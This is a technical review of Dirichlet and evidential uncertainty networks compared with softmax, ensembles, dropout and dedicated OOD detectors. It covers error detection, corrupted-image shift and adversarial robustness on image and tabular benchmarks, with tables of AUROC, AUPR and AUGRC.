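*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares EDL with a plain network, a deep ensemble, DDU and several other methods, all built on ResNet-50. Its purpose is to study a new evaluation metric, so its results don't translate directly into detection rates. The same is true of *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025), which converts each method's output into a set of probability distributions before scoring it. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares an evidential network with a deep ensemble, dropout and DDU on ten image datasets, including plankton, pigs and mouse bones,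 which usefully extends testing beyond CIFAR and SVHN.

Method names need checking before anyone uses such a benchmark. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) lists "Posterior Networks" and "ENN" among its ten baselines, but neither is a Dirichlet network. Its "Posterior Network" is an ordinary softmax classifier with a mixture of Gaussian densities fitted to its features after training. It has no normalizing flow, Dirichlet loss or α parameters. "ENN" stands for epistemic neural network, which averages predictions over eight values of an extra input. A low score for either is not evidence against the methods of Charpentier or Sensoy.

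The comparison in *VOLTA* is unequal in other ways too. On images, the new method uses features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, while its baselines use a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR.

### Purpose-built OOD detectors

Many OOD detectors compute a better score from an ordinary trained classifier. They compete directly with Dirichlet networks because they also need only one trained classifier, and many add little computation to each prediction.

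The energy score is the most similar to vacuity. Ray and Srivastava define the energy of an input as −ln Σ exp(z_k), where the z_k are the logits, and a lower energy means higher confidence. If a Dirichlet network computes its evidence as exp(z_k), one of the two options that Mucsányi and colleagues allowed for EDL, its α_k is exp(z_k) + 1 and its vacuity is K / (Σ exp(z_k) + K). Both scores depend only on Σ exp(z_k), and both fall as it rises, so energy and vacuity from the same network always rank inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. With three classes, for example, the logits (5, 0, 0) give an energy of −5.01 and a vacuity of 0.02, while (2, 0, 0) gives −2.24 and 0.24.

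Comparing EDL with vacuity to softmax with energy therefore compares two training losses, so energy is a better baseline than maximum probability for testing whether the Dirichlet loss helps. Mucsányi and colleagues came close to running this test but did not include energy as a separate method. They applied the vacuity formula to the logits of methods without a Dirichlet output. For one of these, a Gaussian-process classifier, vacuity was the best score for detecting corruption at severities two to five, but for dropout it did worse than ordinary entropy.

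One of the two feature-based detectors in the comparison, the Mahalanobis method, measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary, and combines the distances from several layers. It ranked first on ImageNet at severities one and two and on CIFAR-10 at every severity, far ahead of both Dirichlet networks. But it had an unfair advantage, because it learned how to weight the layers from examples of severity-two corruption. On ImageNet this advantage didn't carry over to stronger corruption, and at severities four and five the method ranked below EDL, the Posterior Network and softmax.

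DDU fits a density to the features without seeing any OOD examples, which makes it a fairer comparison. Neither DDU nor the Dirichlet networks had a consistent advantage. On ImageNet at severity two, DDU ranked last, behind both Dirichlet networks, with an AUROC of 67.5%. On CIFAR-10 it ranked eighth, and they ranked 17th and 18th. DDU was no longer fast on ImageNet, where it took 2.4 seconds per batch, longer than dropout.

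The Mahalanobis method was the worst at detecting the classifier's errors on both datasets. Features that reveal damage to an input may not show whether the classifier labelled it wrongly. Detecting both would require running the method alongside another score, such as the softmax entropy that Mucsányi and colleagues paired it with.

These results concern only damaged pictures of familiar objects. For new classes, it would be useful to also compare nearest-neighbour scores, which measure the distance from an image's features to the closest training examples without assuming how each class's features are distributed. OpenOOD's near and far datasets would suit this test because the benchmark covers uncertainty methods as well as dedicated detectors. The tester should train one softmax network and one Dirichlet network with the same architecture, then score both using energy, nearest-neighbour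 distance and maximum probability. Any difference between the networks on the same score would then come from the training.

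## Detecting the model's own mistakes

Classifiers also make mistakes on familiar inputs, often because the input is ambiguous. A score for detecting mistakes therefore has to reflect both ambiguity and unfamiliarity. The predicted class probabilities already reflect both, so the precision of a Dirichlet network adds less here than in OOD detection.

### Why total uncertainty suits this task

The best way to minimize errors among accepted predictions is to reject the inputs with the highest probability of error, whatever its cause. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970. For OOD detection, the best score is the density of OOD inputs at a point divided by the density of ID inputs there. This ratio doesn't depend on the class labels, so the best score for one task can be poor for the other.

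If the predicted probabilities are accurate, the probability of error is 1 minus the maximum probability. Entropy is a slightly worse signal of error because it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. With ten classes, a 50/50 split between two of them is wrong half the time and has an entropy of 0.69 nats. A prediction of 60% for one class, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine, is wrong 40% of the time but has an entropy of 1.55 nats. Rejecting the highest-entropy predictions first would remove the second prediction before the first, even though the second is more likely to be correct.

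*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) argues that the uncertainty measure should match the loss the user cares about. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) tested this on two tabular datasets, Covertype and Poker Hand. Rejecting inputs by a measure of total uncertainty matched to the loss worked better than rejecting them by aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty alone.

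EDL's maximum probability also reflects the amount of evidence. With ten classes and all the evidence for one of them, 10 units of evidence give a maximum probability of 55%, and 100 units give 92%. Adding vacuity to this probability would therefore largely count the same information twice.

Some users could still benefit from a separate epistemic score. If rejected images go to a human expert, rejecting an image helps little when the expert finds it just as ambiguous. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* covers this case by measuring regret, the part of the expected loss that the best possible classifier would avoid. The paper proves that the best score for a user who wants to limit both errors and regret is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties.

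In practice, current methods gain little from combining their two estimates. On the two datasets where total loss and regret clearly ranked the images differently, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates reduced the gap to the ideal trade-off by a median of only 4% and 9%, compared with the method's best single estimate. The methods tested included EDL and the Posterior Network.

### The first results

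Malinin and Gales reported in 2018 that their Prior Network consistently beat softmax and dropout at detecting errors. The table gives their results with maximum probability as the score and errors as the positive class. The last column, AUGRC (lower is better), is calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Method | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax | 0.4% | 98.0% | 26.6% | 0.009% |
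| | Dropout | 0.4% | 97.2% | 33.0% | 0.012% |
| | Prior Network | 0.6% | 99.0% | 43.6% | 0.008% |
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 8.0% | 92.4% | 48.7% | 0.88% |
| | Dropout | 8.0% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 0.87% |
| | Prior Network | 8.5% | 92.2% | 52.7% | 0.97% |

On CIFAR-10, the Prior Network beat the other two methods only on AUPR. It made more errors than they did and had a slightly lower AUROC, so on average it would have left more errors undetected.

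The MNIST result is better, but the Prior Network made about 50% more errors than the softmax network, which raises its AUPR. The Prior Network's one-point lead in AUROC shrinks to 0.4 points if the softmax network uses entropy as its score. The AUGRCs are too close to tell which network is better, because the error rates are rounded to one decimal place.

A year later, in the EnD² paper, Malinin and colleagues used a different measure because AUPR depends on accuracy. They also found that epistemic uncertainty was much worse at detecting errors.

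MNIST results in later papers are also hard to interpret because chance performance can be close to a perfect score. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) lists AUPRs between 99.67% and 99.98% for dropout, two Prior Networks, the Posterior Network and one other method. Correct predictions must be the positive class here, so chance is about 99%, and differences that look negligible in the table may be substantial. The reverse-KL Prior Network's 99.67% covers 58% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, while the Posterior Network's 99.98% covers 97%.

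### Nine Dirichlet networks on the same test

Shen and colleagues also tested how well their nine networks detected their own errors. These are the CIFAR-10 results for maximum probability. Errors are the positive class, and the AUGRC is again calculated from the other figures.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 89.9% | 89.7% | 48.8% | 1.45% |
| Bootstrap Distillation | 89.4% | 90.2% | 52.1% | 1.49% |
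| EnD² | 89.4% | 89.6% | 51.1% | 1.55% |
| S2D | 89.1% | 89.3% | 51.0% | 1.63% |
| Belief Matching | 88.7% | 90.0% | 51.6% | 1.64% |
| I-EDL | 88.2% | 90.4% | 53.8% | 1.70% |
| Posterior Network | 88.4% | 89.2% | 50.7% | 1.78% |
| Reverse-KL Prior Network | 85.4% | 86.6% | 51.3% | 2.74% |
| Natural Posterior Network | 83.2% | 86.4% | 54.4% | 3.31% |

Every AUROC was between 86.0% and 90.4%, and using entropy instead of maximum probability as the score changed the AUROC by at most 0.6 points.

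Ranking the models by AUPR alone puts the Natural Posterior Network first, although it has the lowest accuracy. It was wrong on 16.8% of the images, so it had many more errors to detect than EDL, which was wrong on 10.1%. EDL has the highest accuracy but the lowest AUPR (48.8%, or 49.2% with entropy).

EDL has the best AUGRC and the Natural Posterior Network has the worst. Even if the Natural Posterior Network had ranked all its errors perfectly, its AUGRC would have been 1.41%, barely better than EDL's actual score with an imperfect ranking.

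Accuracy does not explain every difference in AUPR. I-EDL (called Fisher-EDL in the paper) had almost the same accuracy as the Posterior Network, but its AUPR was 3 points higher and its AUROC 1.2 points higher. These gaps are larger than the variation between runs, so I-EDL seems to rank its errors better.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy varied more and had a larger effect.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR | AUGRC |
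|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Distillation | 65.4% | 85.7% | 73.2% | 9.2% |
| EnD² | 65.0% | 85.3% | 72.6% | 9.5% |
| EDL | 62.9% | 84.9% | 74.9% | 10.4% |
| S2D | 61.0% | 84.4% | 74.2% | 11.3% |
| Posterior Network | 58.0% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 13.1% |
| I-EDL | 55.9% | 86.1% | 80.1% | 13.2% |
| Reverse-KL Prior Network | 57.9% | 81.8% | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| Natural Posterior Network | 56.0% | 82.2% | 76.2% | 14.1% |
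| Belief Matching | 54.3% | 82.6% | 76.9% | 14.8% |

I-EDL has the best AUROC and AUPR but is wrong on 44% of the images. Even a perfect ranking of those errors would give it an AUGRC of 9.7%, which is worse than EnD²'s actual result.

The results only partly support Shen and colleagues' claim that distilled networks have a clear advantage in selective classification. I-EDL has a better AUROC than the distilled networks on both datasets. The AUGRCs support the claim only on CIFAR-100 and only for the two methods that copy separately trained networks, mainly because those two are the most accurate.

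Maximum probability detected mistakes better than entropy for all nine methods on CIFAR-100, by 0.3 to 2.5 points of AUROC. This fits the theory, since with a hundred classes there are more ways to divide the remaining probability.

### Comparing models of unequal accuracy

Lower accuracy can raise AUROC as well as AUPR. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, and the eighth and tenth most confident are wrong. Of the 16 pairs of a right and a wrong prediction, one is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 94%. A second classifier is identical except that it also gets the ninth wrong. Its three errors are its three least confident predictions, so its AUROC is 100%. Yet it makes at least as many errors as the first, however many predictions the user accepts. AUGRC correctly ranks the first classifier as better, with 3.0% against 4.5% for the second.

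*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns that AUROC and AUPR encourage researchers to design methods that reduce accuracy. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) rejects comparing these metrics directly between models, because each model makes different errors. Its examples of such comparisons include the 2018 Prior Network paper. Most OOD tests avoid this problem because the same inputs are positive for every model.

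*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) defends AUROC with data from 523 ImageNet classifiers. The rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the classifier with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate. Poor accuracy therefore doesn't generally produce a high AUROC. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the two least accurate networks had the lowest AUROCs. But a weak correlation across many classifiers can't rule out that poor accuracy inflates AUROC in a particular comparison, and AUROC alone would mislead for I-EDL on CIFAR-100.

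The cleanest solution is to compare several scores on one trained network, since the errors are then identical. This works for choosing between entropy and maximum probability, but a Dirichlet loss changes the network. For two different networks, the right metric depends on the question:

- To choose which network to use, compare AUGRC, which counts both the errors a network makes and how well it ranks them. If the user already knows what share of inputs the system must answer, the error rate at that coverage is more direct.
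- To judge the ranking alone, compare AUROC between networks of similar accuracy. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* instead uses a normalized AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. Traub and colleagues object to this version for the same reason as to AURC itself.

### Softmax confidence as a baseline

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields that rarely test their methods against each other's. They found that none beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of causes of failure. The table gives AURCs (lower is better) for convolutional networks on ordinary test images. CAMELYON contains images of tissue samples, and iWildCam contains photographs of wild animals. ConfidNet learns to predict the probability of the true class, while Deep Gamblers learns when to abstain.

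| Score | CIFAR-10 | CAMELYON | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.56% | 1.0% | 6.2% |
| Softmax confidence, averaged over 50 dropout passes | 0.52% | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| ConfidNet | 0.53% | 0.5% | 14.3% |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.54% | 0.4% | 10.1% |

ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers were clearly better on the tissue images but much worse on the animal images. Jaeger and colleagues count the dropout average as a softmax baseline, so their conclusion covers averages over several forward passes as well as single passes.

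The ranking of ConfidNet and dropout also depends on the metric. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC, as its designers had reported, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. Dropout did better on AURC, which takes both into account, on each dataset.

Neither the benchmark nor the follow-up by Traub and colleagues included Dirichlet networks, so the benchmark's conclusion can't be applied to them directly. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* includes EDL and the Posterior Network, but it mainly examines whether methods rank the same across tasks. The most direct evidence comes from Mucsányi and colleagues, who found that both Dirichlet networks did worse than softmax when abstaining.

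A rough comparison between studies also favours softmax. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, a small convolutional network using softmax confidence had an accuracy of 94.4% and an AUROC of 93.7% for detecting its mistakes on CIFAR-10, and 73.3% and 87.3% on CIFAR-100. All nine Dirichlet networks tested by Shen and colleagues scored lower on both measures on both datasets. The networks and training differed, so the loss may not explain the gap, but the Dirichlet results are not impressive in absolute terms.

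*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) describes a fairer comparison. Its simplified evidential classifiers apply the loss to the mean of the Dirichlet instead of averaging the loss over the whole distribution. The paper proves that an ordinary softmax classifier is a special case of these, so softmax can be compared with evidential variants using the same task (recognizing 30 spoken words), data and optimizer.

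Such comparisons also need enough numerical precision. When one logit is far ahead of the others, the computer rounds the softmax probability to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions become tied. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected 82% of predictions in the usual 32-bit precision. Calculating the softmax in 64-bit precision raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9% without changing the network. With ten classes, the softmax probability rounds to 1 when the top logit leads by about 20, but EDL's would do so only with hundreds of millions of units of evidence. Low precision could therefore lower the softmax baseline's AUROC by 9 points and leave EDL's unchanged.

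## Dataset shift and corrupted images

A classifier that trained on clear photographs may later have to work with foggy, blurred or noisy ones. This is dataset shift: the inputs change, but the classes stay the same. A truck in fog is still a truck, so the classifier can still be right about it, which it can't be about an object of an unknown class. (Changes that someone designs to fool the classifier are a different problem, covered in the next section.)

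The usual test sets come from Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who in 2019 artificially corrupted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. The corrupted version of CIFAR-10 is called CIFAR-10-C. Researchers normally train the classifier on clean images only.

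### Tracking accuracy and spotting damage

A tester can use corrupted images to check whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls, or mix them with clean images to measure how well the uncertainty score separates the two, as in an OOD test.

A perfect result on the separation test may be undesirable. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of slightly blurred images correctly. A perfect detector flags all of them, so a user who rejects flagged images discards 900 correct predictions in every 1,000 to avoid 100 errors. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) want uncertainty to increase with the shift, but only on the assumption that the shift lowers accuracy.

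A score that is ideal for catching errors can therefore look mediocre at separating damaged images from clean ones. If a classifier is 95.2% accurate on clean images and 57.5% accurate on badly damaged ones, an uncertainty score that is high for every wrong prediction and low for every right one flags 42.5% of the damaged images and 4.8% of the clean ones. Its AUROC is (1 + 0.425 − 0.048)/2, or 69%. A realistic score should do somewhat better, because some correct predictions on badly damaged images are lucky guesses that deserve high uncertainty, but there is no reason to want 100%.

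Separation is the right test only when a user wants to know about the damage itself, for example to find out that a lens needs cleaning. Even then, the average score over many images may be enough.

### Softmax, dropout and ensembles under shift

The usual measure for the other test is calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a network is 90% confident in 100 predictions and gets 70 right, that group's gap is 0.20.

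Ovadia and colleagues compared softmax, dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and several other methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 types of corruption, each at five severities. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the severity increased. The ensemble had the highest accuracy on corrupted images and, at the higher severities, the lowest calibration error.

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant chosen on held-out clean images. It gave good calibration on clean and slightly damaged images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the damage became more severe. Good calibration on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on shifted data.

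Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble did well only because it had more parameters. Doubling the number of filters in single networks and dropout networks did not improve their results under medium or heavy corruption. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five members.

A Bayesian network did better than the ensemble on rotated and shifted MNIST digits, but not on the other datasets. In a test on advertising data, shifted by replacing categories with random ones, dropout overtook the ensemble on one measure once more than 60% of the values were random.

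In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C at severity five. BatchEnsemble approximates an ensemble with less computation and memory by having its members share most of their weights. Each cell gives the result on clean images first, then on corrupted images. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the method gave to the correct class, and lower is better.

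| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 94.1% / 55.8% | 0.034 / 0.323 | 0.24 / 2.55 | 0.07 / 0.33 |
| Dropout | 93.6% / 57.8% | 0.021 / 0.251 | 0.21 / 2.05 | 0.12 / 0.45 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% / 57.5% | 0.007 / 0.206 | 0.15 / 1.68 | 0.14 / 0.59 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% / 54.7% | 0.032 / 0.308 | 0.23 / 2.36 | 0.09 / 0.40 |

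The 0.3-point difference in accuracy between dropout and the ensemble on the damaged images is within the margin of error. The ensemble was better calibrated but still far too confident. If a method is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the ensemble, which was right 57.5% of the time, had an average confidence of about 78%, and the single network, which was right 55.8% of the time, had an average confidence of about 88%.

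Assigning each of the ten classes a probability of 10% every time gives a log loss of ln 10, or 2.30. At severity five, the single network and BatchEnsemble did worse than that, even though they classified more than half of the images correctly.

Neither study included a Dirichlet network, so these figures are only a baseline for one. Calibration error alone would be a poor basis for the comparison, because a network can have a low error on damaged images without reacting to the damage. For example, a network that is 75% confident in every prediction, with an accuracy of 95% on clean images and 57% on damaged ones, has calibration errors of 0.20 and 0.18. The second is lower than the ensemble's 0.206. This matters for EDL, which Mucsányi and colleagues found to be very uncertain even on clean CIFAR-10 images. A fair comparison would also report log loss and the calibration error on clean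 images.

### The Posterior Network's shift experiment

In their 2020 Posterior Network paper, Charpentier and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on 15 types of damage to CIFAR-10 images. For each severity, they averaged the precision α₀ over the images and compared it with the average at severity one. The Posterior Network's precision fell the most as the damage increased, while its accuracy remained high. The other methods' confidence stayed about the same, even as they made more errors.

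This is the right direction and supports the claim that a density model reacts to damage. It supports the paper's claim of state-of-the-art "uncertainty calibration under dataset shifts" less strongly, because the experiment compares changes in confidence with changes in accuracy but doesn't measure the gap between confidence and accuracy.

A few images can also dominate a ratio of averages. Suppose 10 images in 100 have a precision of 10,000 and the other 90 have a precision of 100, so the average is 1,090. If damage reduces the precision of the first 10 to 100, the average falls by 91%, even though precision is unchanged for the other 90. Precision based on a density can vary this widely because the density may be very high at a few points.

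A larger relative change does not mean better calibration either. In the results of Zamyatin and colleagues, average entropy rose by a similar factor for the single network (4.5) and the ensemble (4.4), yet the single network's calibration error was more than 50% higher than the ensemble's.

The best evidence on the separation test with standard corruptions is still the ImageNet comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which dropout and the ensemble beat EDL and the Posterior Network at every severity.

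### Why EDL fell to chance on "corrupted" CIFAR-100

Shen and colleagues re-tested nine Dirichlet methods on corrupted images as well as house numbers, clothes and TinyImageNet photographs. EDL told the corrupted images from the clean ones with an AUROC of 98.7% when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, but 50.5%, no better than guessing, when the familiar data was CIFAR-100.

Shen and colleagues made these images from the clean test images with Gaussian blur, contrast rescaling and pixel permutation. The images are not from the standard corrupted sets and have no severity levels. Permutation moves the pixels to random positions, which keeps the colours but destroys every shape. Hein and colleagues used a similar method to make noise images, half of them by permuting the pixels of training images, and observed that the results had no similarity to CIFAR-10 images.

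If Shen and colleagues applied all three steps to each image, as the recipe suggests, no classifier could recognize the objects. The test then measures how well a method detects noise, which is a far OOD task. The argument against perfect separation doesn't apply here, so a good method should flag all of these images.

*Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (2022) describes an earlier test that used the same kind of corruption and included softmax and dropout. The table shows the AUROCs from both papers, except those for Bootstrap Distillation. The 2024 figures use mutual information, and the softmax figures use entropy.

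| Method | CIFAR-10, 2024 | CIFAR-100, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 2022 | CIFAR-100, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 98.7% | 50.5% | – | – |
| I-EDL | 95.1% | 54.8% | – | – |
| Belief Matching | 98.8% | 64.8% | 94.6% | 63.0% |
| Reverse-KL Prior Network | 77.6% | 72.9% | – | – |
| Posterior Network | 96.8% | 57.9% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Natural Posterior Network | 14.9% | 53.2% | – | – |
| EnD² | 95.7% | 68.4% | – | – |
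| S2D | 90.3% | 31.6% | – | – |
| Softmax | – | – | 85.9% | 65.8% |
| Dropout | – | – | 86.8% | 64.4% |

Methods other than EDL also show this fall. In the 2024 test, six of the eight methods lost between 27 and 59 points when CIFAR-100 replaced CIFAR-10. In the 2022 test, softmax and dropout each lost more than 20 points, so the Dirichlet output can't be the whole cause. The Posterior Network lost only 6 points in 2022 but 39 in 2024, which suggests that the size of the fall depends heavily on the details of the network and its training.

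Shen and colleagues don't explain the fall. Low accuracy on CIFAR-100 can't be the whole reason, because the tests on Fashion-MNIST and TinyImageNet used the same familiar images, and EDL's AUROC there was about 74%. The extra drop of about 23 points must come from the noise images, which means EDL was more certain about scrambled pixels than about photographs of real objects.

The most likely reason is feature collapse in the network's last layers. The 2022 paper gives some evidence for this, but only on CIFAR-10. Its method leaves a trained classifier unchanged and adds a small Dirichlet network that uses features from several of the classifier's layers. With mutual information as the score, this method detected the corrupted images with an AUROC of 100.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version that used only the final layer. The earlier layers evidently held useful information that the final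 layer had lost.

The variation between runs fits this explanation too. On CIFAR-100, EDL's result varied by 6.8 points for the corrupted images but only 0.5 for TinyImageNet, and the Posterior Network's varied by 11.6 points for the corrupted images. Noise images look much alike, so a network may treat nearly all of them the same way, giving them high evidence after one training run and low evidence after the next. If so, ten thousand such images provide little more information than a handful.

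It is less clear why CIFAR-100 makes this worse. Blurred noise might look more like CIFAR-100 classes such as "sea", "cloud" and "plain", which a network can recognize by colour and texture, than like the CIFAR-10 classes, which are all animals and vehicles. Checking which classes the network assigned to the noise would test this. The difference could also come from the networks, since the 2022 test used VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-100.

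The 2022 paper's own method did much better on the corrupted CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 90.8%, but the comparison isn't fair because its training procedure used images with the same kinds of corruption to decide when to stop. This stopping rule can matter a lot even without a Dirichlet output. On CIFAR-10, retraining only the last layer of the ordinary softmax classifier with the same rule raised its AUROC on corrupted images from 85.9% to 93.1%.

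## Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. People often can't see the alteration. Natural corruption such as fog doesn't depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker searches for the alteration that harms the classifier most.

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, if a step moves the image further from the original than a chosen distance (the attack radius), brings it back within that distance. PGD usually does more damage, so FGSM alone is a weak test of a defence.

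A Dirichlet network could still be useful after an attack changes its prediction if it returns little evidence for the new prediction, because the user could then reject the input.

### The early claims

In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues used FGSM to attack networks trained on MNIST and on five CIFAR-10 classes. They found that EDL was very uncertain about the images it got wrong. On MNIST, dropout classified more of the attacked digits correctly than EDL did, but was overconfident about its mistakes.

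In their 2019 paper, Malinin and Gales also trained Prior Networks on attacked images. This doesn't rule out attacks that change the prediction and escape detection, but they took more computation than against dropout or ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a network the correct labels of attacked images.

### Attacks on four Dirichlet networks

Kopetzki and colleagues ran the first large study of adversarial attacks on these networks. They attacked EDL, the reverse-KL Prior Network, the Posterior Network and EnD² on two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10) and two tabular ones (Segment and the motor-current readings). The study covers more than 138,800 combinations of dataset, network, attack, radius and random seed.

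The experiments used two kinds of attack. A label attack raises the cross-entropy loss to change the predicted class. An uncertainty attack raises or lowers the differential entropy to make a familiar input look unfamiliar or an unfamiliar one look familiar. For each kind, the experiments used PGD, FGSM and a crude alternative that draws ten noisy copies of the input and keeps the most harmful one.

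The radius is the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these range from 0 to 1, a change with a radius of 0.5, spread evenly over them, shifts each by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 brightness steps.

Kopetzki and colleagues argue that a network should ideally give an attacked image the same class and uncertainty as the original, because the alteration has no meaning and a person would not notice it. Such a network would detect attacks no better than chance, since its uncertainty would be the same for attacked and clean images. Poor attack detection is therefore a fault only when the attack has changed the prediction.

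### Certainty as a sign of a correct prediction

The first test used differential entropy to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones under PGD label attacks. The table gives the AUPR at each attack radius.

| Network | CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Motor data, no attack | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 97.9% | 85.9% | 57.2% | 10.2% | 2.4% | 99.9% | 22.9% | 6.0% |
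| Prior Network | 92.9% | 77.7% | 60.5% | 37.6% | 11.3% | 99.8% | 10.5% | 0.7% |
| Posterior Network | 98.7% | 88.6% | 56.2% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 99.7% | 8.3% | 3.6% |
| EnD² | 97.6% | 91.8% | 78.3% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 11.9% | 0.4% |

Correct predictions are the positive class, so most of EDL's drop to 10.2% comes from its lower accuracy. Boyd and colleagues' formula for the lowest possible AUPR implies that, at radius 2, EDL classified at most about 5% of the images correctly and EnD² at most about 0.1%, too few for any uncertainty score to have been of much use.

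The Prior Network had the highest AUPR on CIFAR-10 from radius 0.5 upwards. Attacks were also slightly less likely to change its predictions, perhaps because training on OOD images is a mild form of robust training, so its higher AUPR may only reflect its better accuracy under attack. On the motor data, the performance of all four networks collapsed at the smallest radius.

### Detecting the attack

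The second test used differential entropy to distinguish clean inputs from inputs altered by PGD label attacks. It included equal numbers of each, so random guessing would give an AUPR of 50% and the lowest possible AUPR is 31%, whichever group counts as positive.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | Motor data, 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 48.4% | 46.9% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 48.2% | 38.2% | 37.2% | 41.7% |
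| Prior Network | 53.3% | 56.0% | 55.6% | 49.2% | 35.4% | 38.8% | 31.4% | 40.9% | 53.5% |
| Posterior Network | 63.4% | 66.9% | 42.1% | 32.9% | 31.2% | 47.7% | 36.9% | 85.0% | 99.0% |
| EnD² | 55.8% | 60.5% | 57.3% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 53.5% | 35.0% | 32.6% | 33.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the best detection result at any radius was 66.9%, and EDL was below chance at every radius. Larger alterations were harder to detect, although Kopetzki and colleagues had expected them to be easier because they take the image further from the training data. At radius 4, the Posterior Network and EnD² assigned higher certainty to nearly every attacked image than to the clean ones.

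An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can sharpen the Dirichlet even if the attacker never tried to influence the uncertainty, because adding evidence for a wrong class raises the loss. If a network with ten classes returns no evidence for the true class and E units for a wrong one, the cross-entropy is ln(10 + E), which is 2.3 when E is zero, 4.7 when E is 100 and 6.9 when E is 1,000.

Mutual information and precision gave similar results. FGSM attacks and random noise were mostly easier to detect than PGD attacks, which fits the encouraging results of the early FGSM tests.

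The Posterior Network detected large perturbations of the motor data, with AUPRs of 85.0% at radius 2 and 99.0% at radius 4. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that its density model works better on tabular data. A large perturbation can move a reading into a region where the density is close to zero. But a radius of 0.1 was enough to change most of the network's predictions, and detection at that radius was slightly worse than guessing.

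### Attacking the uncertainty itself

An attacker may try to change a model's uncertainty estimate without changing the predicted class. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes two motives. One is to put a system out of service by making familiar inputs look uncertain, so that the system rejects every input or sends it to a human. The other is to get uncertain inputs past a check that should have stopped them, by making them look certain.

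Kopetzki and colleagues tried both on networks that had to tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN. In the table, the attacker alters either the familiar CIFAR-10 images or the SVHN house numbers and leaves the others clean. The scores are AUPRs for differential entropy under PGD attacks.

| Network | No attack | CIFAR-10 altered, 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | SVHN altered, 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
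| EDL | 80.3% | 62.4% | 21.7% | 16.5% | 58.2% | 34.6% | 23.9% |
| Prior Network | 54.4% | 40.1% | 17.9% | 15.4% | 40.7% | 19.5% | 15.7% |
| Posterior Network | 81.8% | 64.3% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 60.5% | 23.3% | 19.8% |
| EnD² | 82.8% | 71.4% | 28.9% | 15.4% | 72.0% | 20.8% | 15.4% |

The paper's AUPR scores fit only if the familiar CIFAR-10 images were the positives, although its labels (1 for OOD images, 0 for familiar ones) suggest the reverse. The test sets contain 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 SVHN images. With CIFAR-10 as positives, chance is 27.8% and the lowest possible AUPR is 15.4%, which equals the lowest score reported. With SVHN as positives, no score could have been below about 51%.

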